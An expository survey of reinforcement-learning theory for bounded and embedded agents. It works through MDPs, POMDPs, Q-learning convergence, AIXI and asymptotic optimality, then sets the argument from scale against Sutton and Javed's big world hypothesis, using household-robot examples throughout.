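# Bounded observation and computation in reinforcement-learning agents embedded in their environments

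## Optimal policies, and the limits on what an agent can observe and compute

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect reward. Its classical theory mostly concerns agents that eventually settle on an optimal policy, a rule for acting whose expected long-run reward no other rule exceeds. A real agent is a finite machine inside the world it acts on. Its sensors cover a small part of that world, and its memory and computing power are limited. Researchers disagree about what such a machine should aim for. Each position keeps some of the classical theory and rejects the rest, so the disagreement is hard to follow without that theory's vocabulary.

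The agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a single number), and the agent chooses its next action based on what has happened so far.

### Markov decision processes

The simplest model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $T(x,a,x')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $x'$ after action $a$ in state $x$, and a function $R(x,a)$ that gives the expected reward. The Markov property is the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP also assumes that the agent always observes the current state, though it may be unsure what its actions will do.

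A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Its value function is the reward it can expect from each starting state:

$$V^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid x_0 = x \,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite and puts more weight on early ones, as if the interaction had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). It also sets how far ahead the agent looks. A robot that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ has a horizon of about two seconds. The main alternative to discounting is the average reward per step over an infinite run, which is unaffected by anything the agent earns in finite time.

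A household robot sweeps floors, and we assume for now that only its battery level matters. With a full battery it cleans, which earns 2 and leaves the battery low. With a low battery it can either sweep feebly, which earns 0.8 and leaves the battery low, or dock, which earns nothing and refills the battery. Alternating between cleaning and docking earns 1 per step on average, so it is better than feeble sweeping under average reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, starting from a low battery, alternating is worth $2\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ and always sweeping feebly is worth $0.8/(1-\gamma)$. Alternating is therefore better only if $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3, and for smaller $\gamma$ the optimal policy never docks.

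The optimal value function $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \left[ R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x,a,x')\, V^*(x') \right]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's two values are about 10.53 for a full battery and 9.47 for a low one. From a low battery, docking is worth $0.9 \times 10.53 = 9.47$, while sweeping once and then acting optimally is worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 9.47 = 9.33$, so the optimal policy docks.

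An optimal policy must be best from every starting state at once, so it is not obvious that one exists. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, proves that one does for finite MDPs, those with finitely many states and actions. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines an operation that turns one guess at the values into another. Applying it to two different guesses multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$, so repeating it leads from any guess to the same fixed point. Because there are finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum in each state. A policy that always chooses such an action earns the fixed-point value from every state, and no other policy that looks only at the current state earns more. Policies that consult the whole past cannot earn more either, because for any such policy and any starting state, some memoryless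 policy visits each pair of state and action with the same discounted frequency and so earns the same reward.

The shrinking argument fails for average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, recount a different proof, which goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. The difference between two policies' discounted values is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, so it is either zero everywhere or changes sign only finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so their ranking stops changing once $\gamma$ passes some threshold below 1. A policy that is best above this threshold stays best as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it is also optimal for average reward. For the sweeping robot, the threshold is 2/3.

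### Partial observability and agent state

A real household robot cannot directly observe the state of the house. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. The environment still has a state that obeys the Markov property, but the agent receives only an observation whose probabilities depend on that state.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, analyze a corridor of four cells that can serve as the robot's environment. Numbering the cells from the west, the dock is in cell 3, and the other three cells look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three identical cells. If it moves east and does not find the dock, the probabilities of cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and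 0.45. After a second unsuccessful move east they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so moving west is now the better choice. A deterministic rule that used only the latest observation would have to choose the same move in all three cells. If that move were east, a robot in cell 4 would push against the wall until an error carried it west to the dock, which takes ten moves on average.

So a good policy for a POMDP has to use the history, the whole sequence of actions and observations so far. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra use the fact that a belief state, a probability distribution over environment states such as the triples above, contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing the next action. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies again. But there are infinitely many beliefs, and Murphy calls computing the belief state and the resulting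 optimal policy "wildly intractable".

"State" now has two meanings, which coincide in an MDP. The environment state is everything that determines how the environment will respond next, whether or not the agent can see it. The agent state is the finite summary the agent keeps of its history. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the practical condition that the agent must be able to compute each summary from the one before, because it cannot go back over its whole history within a time step. In the corridor, the environment state is the robot's cell. The agent state might be three probabilities rounded to two decimals, or a count of moves since the robot last saw the dock.

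Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, build their definition of a bounded agent on this. An agent in general is any function $\lambda$ from histories to probabilities of actions. A bounded agent is one that somebody could specify with four parts: a finite set of agent states $\mathcal{S}$, a starting state $s_0$, an update rule $u$ and a policy $\pi$, such that after every history $h_t$

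$$\lambda(\cdot \mid h_t) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \ \text{ for } t > 0.$$

The agent state here includes everything about the agent that can change, including its memory, its learned parameters and the weights of its neural network. Learning is therefore part of the update rule. The policy $\pi$ stays fixed even while the robot's behaviour improves from week to week, because the improvement happens in $s_t$. Requiring the number of agent states to be finite is a weak condition. A robot with one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible agent states, more than it could visit in the lifetime of the universe. Most of the interesting questions are about how many states an agent has and how it uses them, and knowing only that the number is finite answers few of them.

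### Three limits

Discussions of bounded agents often run together three limits that have different causes and different remedies.

The agent does not see the environment state. If a closed bedroom door hides a spill, the robot cannot detect it through more computation alone. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reflects this in its definitions by separating two limits. A bounded input channel is a fixed mapping from all the signals in the world to those that reach the agent, while a bounded representation has finitely many internal states. Memory can make up for some of what the channel leaves out, as it does in the corridor, but only where past observations carry information about the present.

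The agent also cannot store or compute the optimal policy, even when nothing is hidden. Suppose cameras cover every room and a robot must tidy thirty objects, each in any of ten places. That makes $10^{30}$ environment states. The MDP is finite, so an optimal policy exists, but no machine could hold a table with one entry per state. Dynamic programming, the family of algorithms built on the Bellman equation, takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows tenfold with each added object. A short rule such as "put away the nearest misplaced object" may do well, and might even be optimal, but the existence theorem does not guarantee that any short rule is optimal.

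Finally, the agent is part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside through a controller, with an agent inside the world it is trying to change. In this account, an embedded agent has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and modify itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. The robot's processor drains the battery it needs for sweeping, milk keeps spreading across the floor while the robot plans, and its owner can swap its memory card. An MDP can include the battery in the state, but in its usual form it assumes that choosing an action takes no time or resources and that nothing in the house can alter the policy.

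The definition of a bounded agent given above also treats the environment as a separate function, joined to the agent by a fixed list of actions and observations, so an agent can be bounded without being embedded. Demski and Garrabrant argue that being embedded does limit an agent, because an agent inside its environment must be smaller than the environment and therefore cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. The robot would still be embedded in the house even if a data centre did its computing and cameras covered every room.

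### Three kinds of failure

"The agent cannot attain the optimal policy" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no such policy exists, that the agent cannot represent it, or that the agent can represent it but cannot find it.

An optimal policy can fail to exist only if something in the problem is infinite. Suppose a robot may practise for any number of days before it starts work. It earns nothing while practising, and after $n$ days of practice it earns $1 - 1/n$ a day for ever. Under average reward, starting later is always better, but a robot that never starts earns zero. The optimal value is 1, and no policy reaches it. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020) makes the general point that with countably many states, even policies that use the whole history may fall short of the optimal value. This problem is unrelated to the robot's hardware,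 and it does little harm in the example because the robot can get arbitrarily close to 1 by practising long enough.

Whether an optimal policy can be represented does depend on the agent. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) gives an example that can be adapted to a household robot. A resident moves between the kitchen and the study every hour. The robot brings tea to one of the two rooms each hour and never learns whether it chose correctly. At the start, the resident is in the study with probability 3/4. A robot with a single agent state cannot tell odd hours from even ones, so whatever it does, it is right half the time. A second agent state lets it alternate between the rooms, starting with the study, which raises its expected success rate to 3/4, the best possible.

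One bit of memory closes the gap in that case, but in others no finite amount does. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, points out that not every POMDP has an optimal finite-state controller, which is another term for a bounded agent. Under discounting, Hansen's algorithm does reach a controller within any chosen margin of the optimum, and Chatterjee and colleagues prove that such a controller exists for average reward. These controllers can be large, however. On four of Hansen's nine test problems, which had 9.3 environment states on average, the algorithm built controllers with hundreds of states without reaching an optimum. For average reward, approximating the best achievable value is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP. It follows that no general method can compute a sufficient number of agent states for each problem and margin,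 because one could then approximate the best value by testing every controller up to that size.

An agent may also have enough memory to store the best policy but no practical way to find it. If the robot has twenty agent states, four actions and five observations, any deterministic controller of that size fits in under seventy bytes, but there are about $10^{142}$ of them. A large number of policies doesn't by itself make the search hard, since MDPs also have enormous numbers of policies and the Bellman equation makes it possible to find an optimal one without checking them all. But *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) shows that finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) shows that the problem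 is NP-hard even for "blind" controllers, which ignore their observations and choose actions at random with fixed probabilities.

Restricting memory can still make the search for a policy easier. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether an agent can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as desired. The question is undecidable for policies in general, but NP-complete for policies with a fixed amount of memory. All these results are worst-case and concern planning, in which the complete model is available from the start. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Beyond the Markov Property*, a university lecture, distinguish planning from learning, in which the agent has to maximise reward through interaction alone. A robot new to the house faces the learning problem, which is harder.

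Finite agents still have an optimal policy, but the best is chosen from a restricted set of policies. For a fixed number of agent states there are finitely many deterministic controllers, so for a given environment and starting point one of them is at least as good as all the others.

### Four positions and three questions

Much of the dispute is about which set that should be. One position keeps convergence to an optimal policy as the goal and treats the limits as obstacles to work around by approximation. Its main example is Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. A second position starts from the big world hypothesis, the claim that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and holds that the agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution rather than settle on a final one. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* takes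 a third position, that the goal should be the best program the agent's own machine can run. The fourth drops the optimal policy as the standard and judges agents in other ways, for instance against stated alternatives. The four positions disagree on how much of convergence theory survives partial observation and approximation, whether greater capacity would remove the limits or only shift them, and whether the best bounded agent ever stops learning. On the last question, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats learning as a search through a set of possible behaviours and defines a continual learning agent as one that never ends its search.

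## The case for convergence to an optimal policy as the goal

The main reason for keeping convergence as the goal is a theorem that an agent can start with no information about how its environment works and still arrive at an optimal policy. Defenders can admit that no real agent fully meets the theorem's conditions, but still argue that a finite machine needs a fixed standard to approximate, and that a standard isn't wrong just because today's machines fall short of it.

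### Q-learning

The action value $Q^*(x,a)$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and acts optimally from then on. An agent that has these values needs no model of its environment, because it can choose the action with the largest value. For the sweeping robot with a low battery, the values found earlier are 9.47 for docking and 9.33 for sweeping.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates action values from experience. Suppose that at step $n$ the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$, receives the reward $r_n$ and lands in state $y_n$. It then changes one entry in its table:

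$$Q_n(x,a) = (1-\alpha_n)\,Q_{n-1}(x,a) + \alpha_n\left[\, r_n + \gamma \max_b Q_{n-1}(y_n,b) \,\right]$$

The step size $\alpha_n$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in the brackets. If the robot's entries all start at 0 and the step size is 1/2, cleaning once with a full battery raises the entry for cleaning to 1. The next time the robot docks, the entry for docking rises to 0.45, half of $0.9 \times 1$, although docking gives no reward. In this way, the updates pass credit for a reward back to the actions that made it possible.

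Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that in a finite MDP with bounded rewards, every entry converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1. The agent must keep a separate entry for every state and action, and it must try every action in every state infinitely often. Its step sizes must also satisfy two conditions for each pair of state and action, where $\alpha_i$ is the step size on the $i$-th visit to that pair:

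$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

Because a table stores each estimate in a separate entry, correcting one doesn't change the others. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. A table takes little memory when the state is only a battery level, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take $2^{100}$ values, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and the table needs an entry for each action at each value.

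The robot must visit every state-action pair infinitely often because rewards and transitions are random, and no finite sample determines an average exactly. Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. The condition concerns only which pairs come up, so the robot can behave badly, or at random, while its table converges to the values of optimal behaviour. The steps need not follow one another, so an experimenter may carry the robot back to the start whenever it gets stuck. In a single unbroken run, though, the robot must always be able to return to every state, so a staircase that it can fall down but not climb back up would break the condition.

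The first condition on step sizes makes the agent forget its initial guess. After a series of updates, that guess still has weight $\prod_i (1-\alpha_i)$ in an entry, which shrinks to zero only if the step sizes have an infinite sum. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the weight never falls below half. The second condition removes noise. If the step size stays at 0.1 and successive samples are independent, the entry keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 23% as large as that of a single sample. An agent in a changing environment might accept this noise to stay up to date, but the theorem assumes an environment whose rules stay the same. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions. Humphrys explains such a schedule as a running average, in which samples have a large effect early on and very little later.

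Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial guesses at the bottom. To take action $a$ in state $x$, the player searches down from the top for a card that records that state and action, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, continuing with only the cards beneath it. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom collects the initial guess, and the game ends. The table after $n$ steps holds exactly the optimal action values of the game with $n$ cards, because each update averages with the same weights as one coin flip. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of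 the real environment, so its optimal values approach $Q^*$.

A machine with a finite lifetime cannot make infinitely many visits, but there are also guarantees for finite times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis, cites a bound by Auer and colleagues on another algorithm's regret relative to an optimal policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is $dS\sqrt{At}$ after $t$ steps, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d$ is roughly the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. The bound on regret per step therefore halves when the agent runs four times as long. It also grows in proportion to $S$, so it gives no guarantee for the robot with the 100-pixel camera within any realistic lifetime.

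### Belief states

Q-learning assumes that the agent sees the environment state. Belief states extend the goal to agents that don't. If $b(x)$ is the probability that the agent currently gives to environment state $x$, then after action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(x') = \frac{O(o \mid a,x') \sum_x T(x,a,x')\, b(x)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

Here $O(o \mid a,x')$ is the probability of observing $o$ on arriving in $x'$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

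The probabilities given earlier for the robot in the corridor come from this rule. After the robot's first move east, but before it looks, the probabilities of the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If it then doesn't find the dock, it rules out cell 3 and divides the other three probabilities by 2/3.

The same calculation gives one step of a new process whose states are beliefs. From the belief (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), moving east leads to (0, 0, 1, 0) with probability 1/3 and to (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45) with probability 2/3. The expected reward of an action is the average of $R(x,a)$ under the current belief. The expected reward and the probabilities of the next beliefs depend only on the current belief and the action, so the Markov property holds. The agent always observes the state of this process because it computes that state itself.

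This MDP has infinitely many states, but the shrinking argument still works with discounting, bounded rewards and finitely many actions, so an optimal policy exists. The goal is therefore still meaningful under partial observation, and a defender of convergence can treat the difficulty of computing that policy as a problem for approximation.

### Unknown environments

The agent needs the probabilities $T$ and $O$ to compute a belief, but a robot in a new house doesn't know them. It can treat the identity of the environment as one more hidden fact. It starts with a set of candidate environments and a prior weight for each, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the candidates that predicted its observations well.

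AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies this idea to every environment that a computer program could generate. In Leike's definition, the candidates are all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The prior weight of a candidate $\nu$ is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs ten more bits than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. After a history $h$, AIXI follows the policy

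$$\pi_{\text{AIXI}} \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

where $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the updated weight of $\nu$ and $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if $\nu$ is the real environment. AIXI needs no Markov property, no finite number of environment states and no second chances. It is not a bounded agent, since nothing limits what it has to store or compute.

By construction, AIXI does as well as possible on average under its own prior. Whether it ends up doing well in the environment it actually faces is a different question, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for it. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

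$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all time steps so far goes to zero. The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare. Both standards rescale values so that a constant reward of 1/2 has the value 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under computable discounting, no deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments. For example, suppose an agent has two levers and $\gamma = 0.9$. In environment $\mu$, the up lever always pays 1/2 and the down lever pays 0. Pulling down three times in a row would cut the agent's value at the start of the run to about 0.36 at most, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making such runs after some time $T$. Environment $\nu$ is identical except that after $T$, the third consecutive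 down and every later down pay 1. Because the agent no longer makes such runs, its history is the same in both environments and it never discovers the higher reward. It earns at most 1/2 per step in $\nu$, while always pulling down after $T$ would be worth 0.81.

This construction fails against an agent that explores at random. If the agent starts a run of three downs at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, the chance that it is exploring at any given step goes to zero, yet with probability 1 it makes infinitely many such runs. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use random exploration to build an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq usually takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. Sometimes it instead follows an "expedition", a plan of one or more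 steps chosen to reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. The less information it expects to gain, the less likely it is to explore. Under its prior, the total information to gain is finite, so exploration dies away while its predictions become accurate for every course of action. The proof requires that the agent not become ever more far-sighted, which ordinary discounting ensures. The strong standard is therefore attainable in principle, although Lattimore and Hutter's theorem is sometimes taken to rule it out.

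AIXI doesn't meet even the weak standard. Leike recounts a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI eventually stops exploring because its current strategy looks good enough. If the environment then changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, AIXI can stay 1/2 below the optimal value forever. The choice of prior can harm performance even more. For any computable policy, Leike constructs a prior under which every departure from that policy seems likely to end all reward. AIXI then follows the policy, however poor, as long as the policy earns more than some small amount of reward. Of the optimality standards Leike reviews, only asymptotic optimality is attainable, excludes some policies and doesn't depend on a prior. Thompson sampling meets a version of it in which the expected gap from the optimal value goes to zero. This method picks a candidate environment at random according to its current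 weight, acts optimally for that candidate for a while, and then picks again.

The standard has a serious defect, which Lattimore and Hutter themselves point out. It compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem about this problem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent cannot secure nearly maximal reward for ever. Some untried course of action might then always be better, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. With probability 1, any given event therefore either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to cause it.

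A defender of convergence can answer by restricting the class of environments. Leike proves that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and discounting meets mild conditions. This result is more useful for a robot sweeping a floor than for one working near a staircase, where it might not recover from a fall. For dangerous environments, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, consults the mentor less and less, and eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. This is still a convergence guarantee, but it is relative to the mentor's policy, which may be far from optimal.

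### How nearly a computer could run such agents

A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. This is the most an ordinary computer can do for a problem it cannot solve outright.

Leike proves that AIXI is not computable. If it were, a program could simulate it, so there would be a computable environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, then gives the maximum reward forever once the agent does anything else. That environment is one of AIXI's candidates. While acting in it, AIXI would learn that its current policy gets no reward, and because it gives weight to the true environment, it would expect more reward from departing from that policy. It would therefore have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

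AIXI is easier to approximate than to compute exactly. For any margin $\varepsilon$, there is a limit-computable policy whose value under AIXI's beliefs is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Exact AIXI is harder because it may have to determine whether two actions have exactly equal values, which more accurate estimates can never settle. According to the abstract of Leike's thesis, exact AIXI is not limit computable. The theorems in the thesis prove this for optimal policies in certain environments, but for AIXI they prove only that it is incomputable.

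AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, but another of Leike's results gives a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, under a condition on discounting that a fixed $\gamma$ satisfies. The agent explores whenever the information it could gain exceeds a slowly falling threshold, and otherwise maximises expected reward. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no computable deterministic policy can do as much, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. They thought it unlikely that a computable random policy could succeed, but left the question open.

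Limit computability gives some support to convergence as a goal, because it means that an ordinary computer can approach the ideal by computing for longer. But it puts no limit on time or memory, and none of the guarantees apply to a machine of fixed size. Leike treats AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the computational details, not as a plan for building it, and notes that neural networks easily outperform attempts to approximate it. The case for convergence as a goal for real machines has to rest on what they can achieve with finite capacity.

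### The argument from scale

An environment with a fixed, finite number of states does not grow as computers gain memory. If it has $S$ states and $A$ actions, a deterministic optimal policy needs at most about $S \log_2 A$ bits, so some computer is large enough to store it.

Checkers is the clearest case. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved the game, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and their program cannot lose from the opening position. They built a database of only the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, less than a ten-millionth of the total, and then searched from the opening for replies that would always lead to a known draw or better. No larger machine can improve on this guarantee. Checkers is a favorable example, however, because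 the board is fully visible and the programmers knew the rules. "Optimal" here means the best result guaranteed against any opponent, and a riskier policy might win more often against a particular weak player.

Most problems are much larger than checkers, so the argument also depends on the claim that many of them have simple solutions. Suppose a robot must say whether a 10 by 10 image contains more black pixels than white. A lookup table would have $2^{100}$ rows, but a seven-bit counter is enough to give the right answer every time. The number of states sets an upper limit on how complicated an optimal policy can be, but the policy may be much simpler.

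Leike's account of Atari video games gives some support to this claim. The deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games, working from screens with far too many possible values for any table. Other researchers later matched its results without a neural network, using a weighted sum of well-chosen features. So decent policies for many of these games are much simpler than the screens suggest, though nobody showed that they were optimal. The network failed to score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to get past several obstacles to a key before earning any reward. This suggests that a good policy may be hard to find by trial and error even if it is simple.

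Simple solutions are mathematically rare. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to assign one of two actions to every 100-pixel image, and fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description even ten bits shorter than the full table. The argument from scale therefore depends on the problems people care about being highly unusual. That is plausible, because physical processes and human designs have many regularities, but it is an empirical claim that no convergence theorem proves.

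If simple solutions exist, a large agent has spare capacity for finding them. An agent is overparameterised when it has many more adjustable numbers than a good solution needs. A hundred equal weights and a threshold are enough to compare black and white pixels, and a network with a million weights can make the same comparison in an enormous number of ways. The extra weights can make the best policy easier to reach, because training only has to find one of many equivalent settings, but they don't make that policy any better. People who train neural networks rely on something like this, since networks with more parameters than training examples are often easier to train than small ones and often still do well on new data. But this observed tendency doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach an optimal policy.

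### Large models with fixed weights

In 2026 the practical evidence comes from large language models. A developer trains such a model, partly by reinforcement learning, and then releases it with fixed weights. Every user gets the same function from text to text, which can adapt only to the text of the current session, called its context. These models solve hard mathematical problems and write far more code than a person could. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice. So a model with a finite set of fixed weights can perform a great many tasks that its developers could not have listed in advance, which is roughly what one would expect if many real problems have solutions that fit inside a large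 machine.

A high score is evidence of a model's competence, not its optimality. It shows that the best achievable performance is at least that high. To call the model optimal, one would also have to know that no higher score is possible. This kind of limit is known for checkers, where it has been proved that no policy can force more than a draw, but nobody knows it for open-ended tasks such as research or software engineering. A model that beats every human expert at some task might still collect only half of the available reward. If a new model outscores an older one on the same task, the older one was not optimal.

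Fixed weights also don't show that learning had converged, because they are fixed when the developer stops training, which it can do at any point. The participants in Patel's discussion described systems with plenty of room for improvement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but that its weaker judgement and trouble checking its own work then hold it back. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, asked how far the current recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Even that learner might fall well short of an optimal policy, because the best that a chip can do depends on the chip as well as the environment.

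## The case that the world is always too large for the agent

In their 2024 workshop paper, *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that for many of the problems people care about, an agent is "orders of magnitude smaller" than the environment in which it has to make decisions. Such an agent cannot observe everything that matters or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. Javed and Sutton disagree with the argument from scale, which holds that most problems have simple solutions that overparameterised agents can find, and that growing computing power will make agents overparameterised for problems that are too large for them today.

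### Why a small agent might keep learning

A large environment doesn't by itself force an agent to approximate, as the seven-bit pixel counter showed. Javed used a more exact formulation in a 2023 seminar talk. According to the summary by Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, the agent "cannot represent the optimal value function and policy" even with infinite data. The pixel counter doesn't fit this description, so his formulation identifies the relevant problems better. However, it is much harder to verify that a problem fits it. Counting the states of an environment is straightforward, but showing that an agent cannot represent an optimal policy requires ruling out every policy short enough for the agent to represent, including those nobody has thought of yet.

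Approximation alone doesn't explain why the agent should go on learning, since it could find one good approximation and keep it. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with both researchers, Sutton answers that an agent can fit its approximation to the part of the world it is in and neglect the rest.

For example, suppose a robot can remember only one cleaning rule, and each of the ten rooms in a house needs a different one. The robot earns a reward of 1 an hour with the right rule and nothing with any other. If it divides its time equally among the rooms and never changes its rule, it averages 0.1 an hour. If it relearns the rule in each new room, which takes five hours, it averages 0.95 an hour when it stays for 100 hours and about 0.17 when it stays for six. When it stays for only five hours, it earns nothing and would do better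 to stop learning. A robot that could remember all ten rules and tell the rooms apart could also stop learning once it knew the rules.

The hypothesis affects which algorithms look promising. When a machine's computation is fixed, an algorithm that needs twice as much computation to update each weight can train a network only about half the size. Javed's main conclusion in the 2023 talk was that algorithms that learn continually and need little computation are promising when the hypothesis holds. Javed also presented evidence that algorithms that work well for overparameterised agents can fail in big worlds, and proposed a protocol for testing algorithms under those conditions. If the evidence is right, a benchmark on which every agent has spare capacity may rank algorithms in the wrong order for a robot without spare capacity.

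### Whether more computing power would close the gap

The hypothesis includes an empirical claim about present agents and is often used to support a stronger claim about all future agents. The empirical claim is hard to deny for many problems. A household robot cannot hold an exact description of the friction and wear in its own motors, and a personal assistant cannot directly observe what its user is thinking. The claim is about many problems rather than all of them, so checkers is not a counterexample.

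The stronger claim is that the gap will remain however much computing power agents gain. Sutton calls it obvious that the world is more complex than any agent, because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, because they would be equally complex. An agent needs $n$ bits to track the exact state of another system with $n$ bits of memory, so an agent of the same size would have no memory left for anything else, even if both systems' memory doubled.

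This is a good argument against expecting cheaper computers to solve the problem, since other agents will have them too. It doesn't cover an agent that is far larger than everything else it deals with. It also concerns complete models, which an agent may not need. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random with equal probabilities breaks even on average against any opponent, however complex. To beat a particular opponent on average, the player needs some ability to predict it, and if the opponent's choices come from a long hidden calculation, the player may be unable to achieve the best possible score.

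Sensors also tend to improve along with computers. If a robot's black-and-white camera goes from 10 by 10 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, the number of possible images rises from $2^{100}$ to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, and no plausible increase in memory can keep up. But the task may become only slightly harder. For example, a 20-bit counter is enough to compare the numbers of black and white pixels in the larger image.

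Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make the stronger claim more precise by analysing a setting in which being embedded constrains an agent whatever its capacity. Even if the world is always larger than the agent, the gap might not matter much, for example if more capacity brought the agent to within one per cent of the best achievable reward. Sutton's claim that the approximations will be "severe" is a further empirical claim, which the existence of other agents doesn't establish.

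### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" in the announcement (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, with learning and planning both happening in real time.

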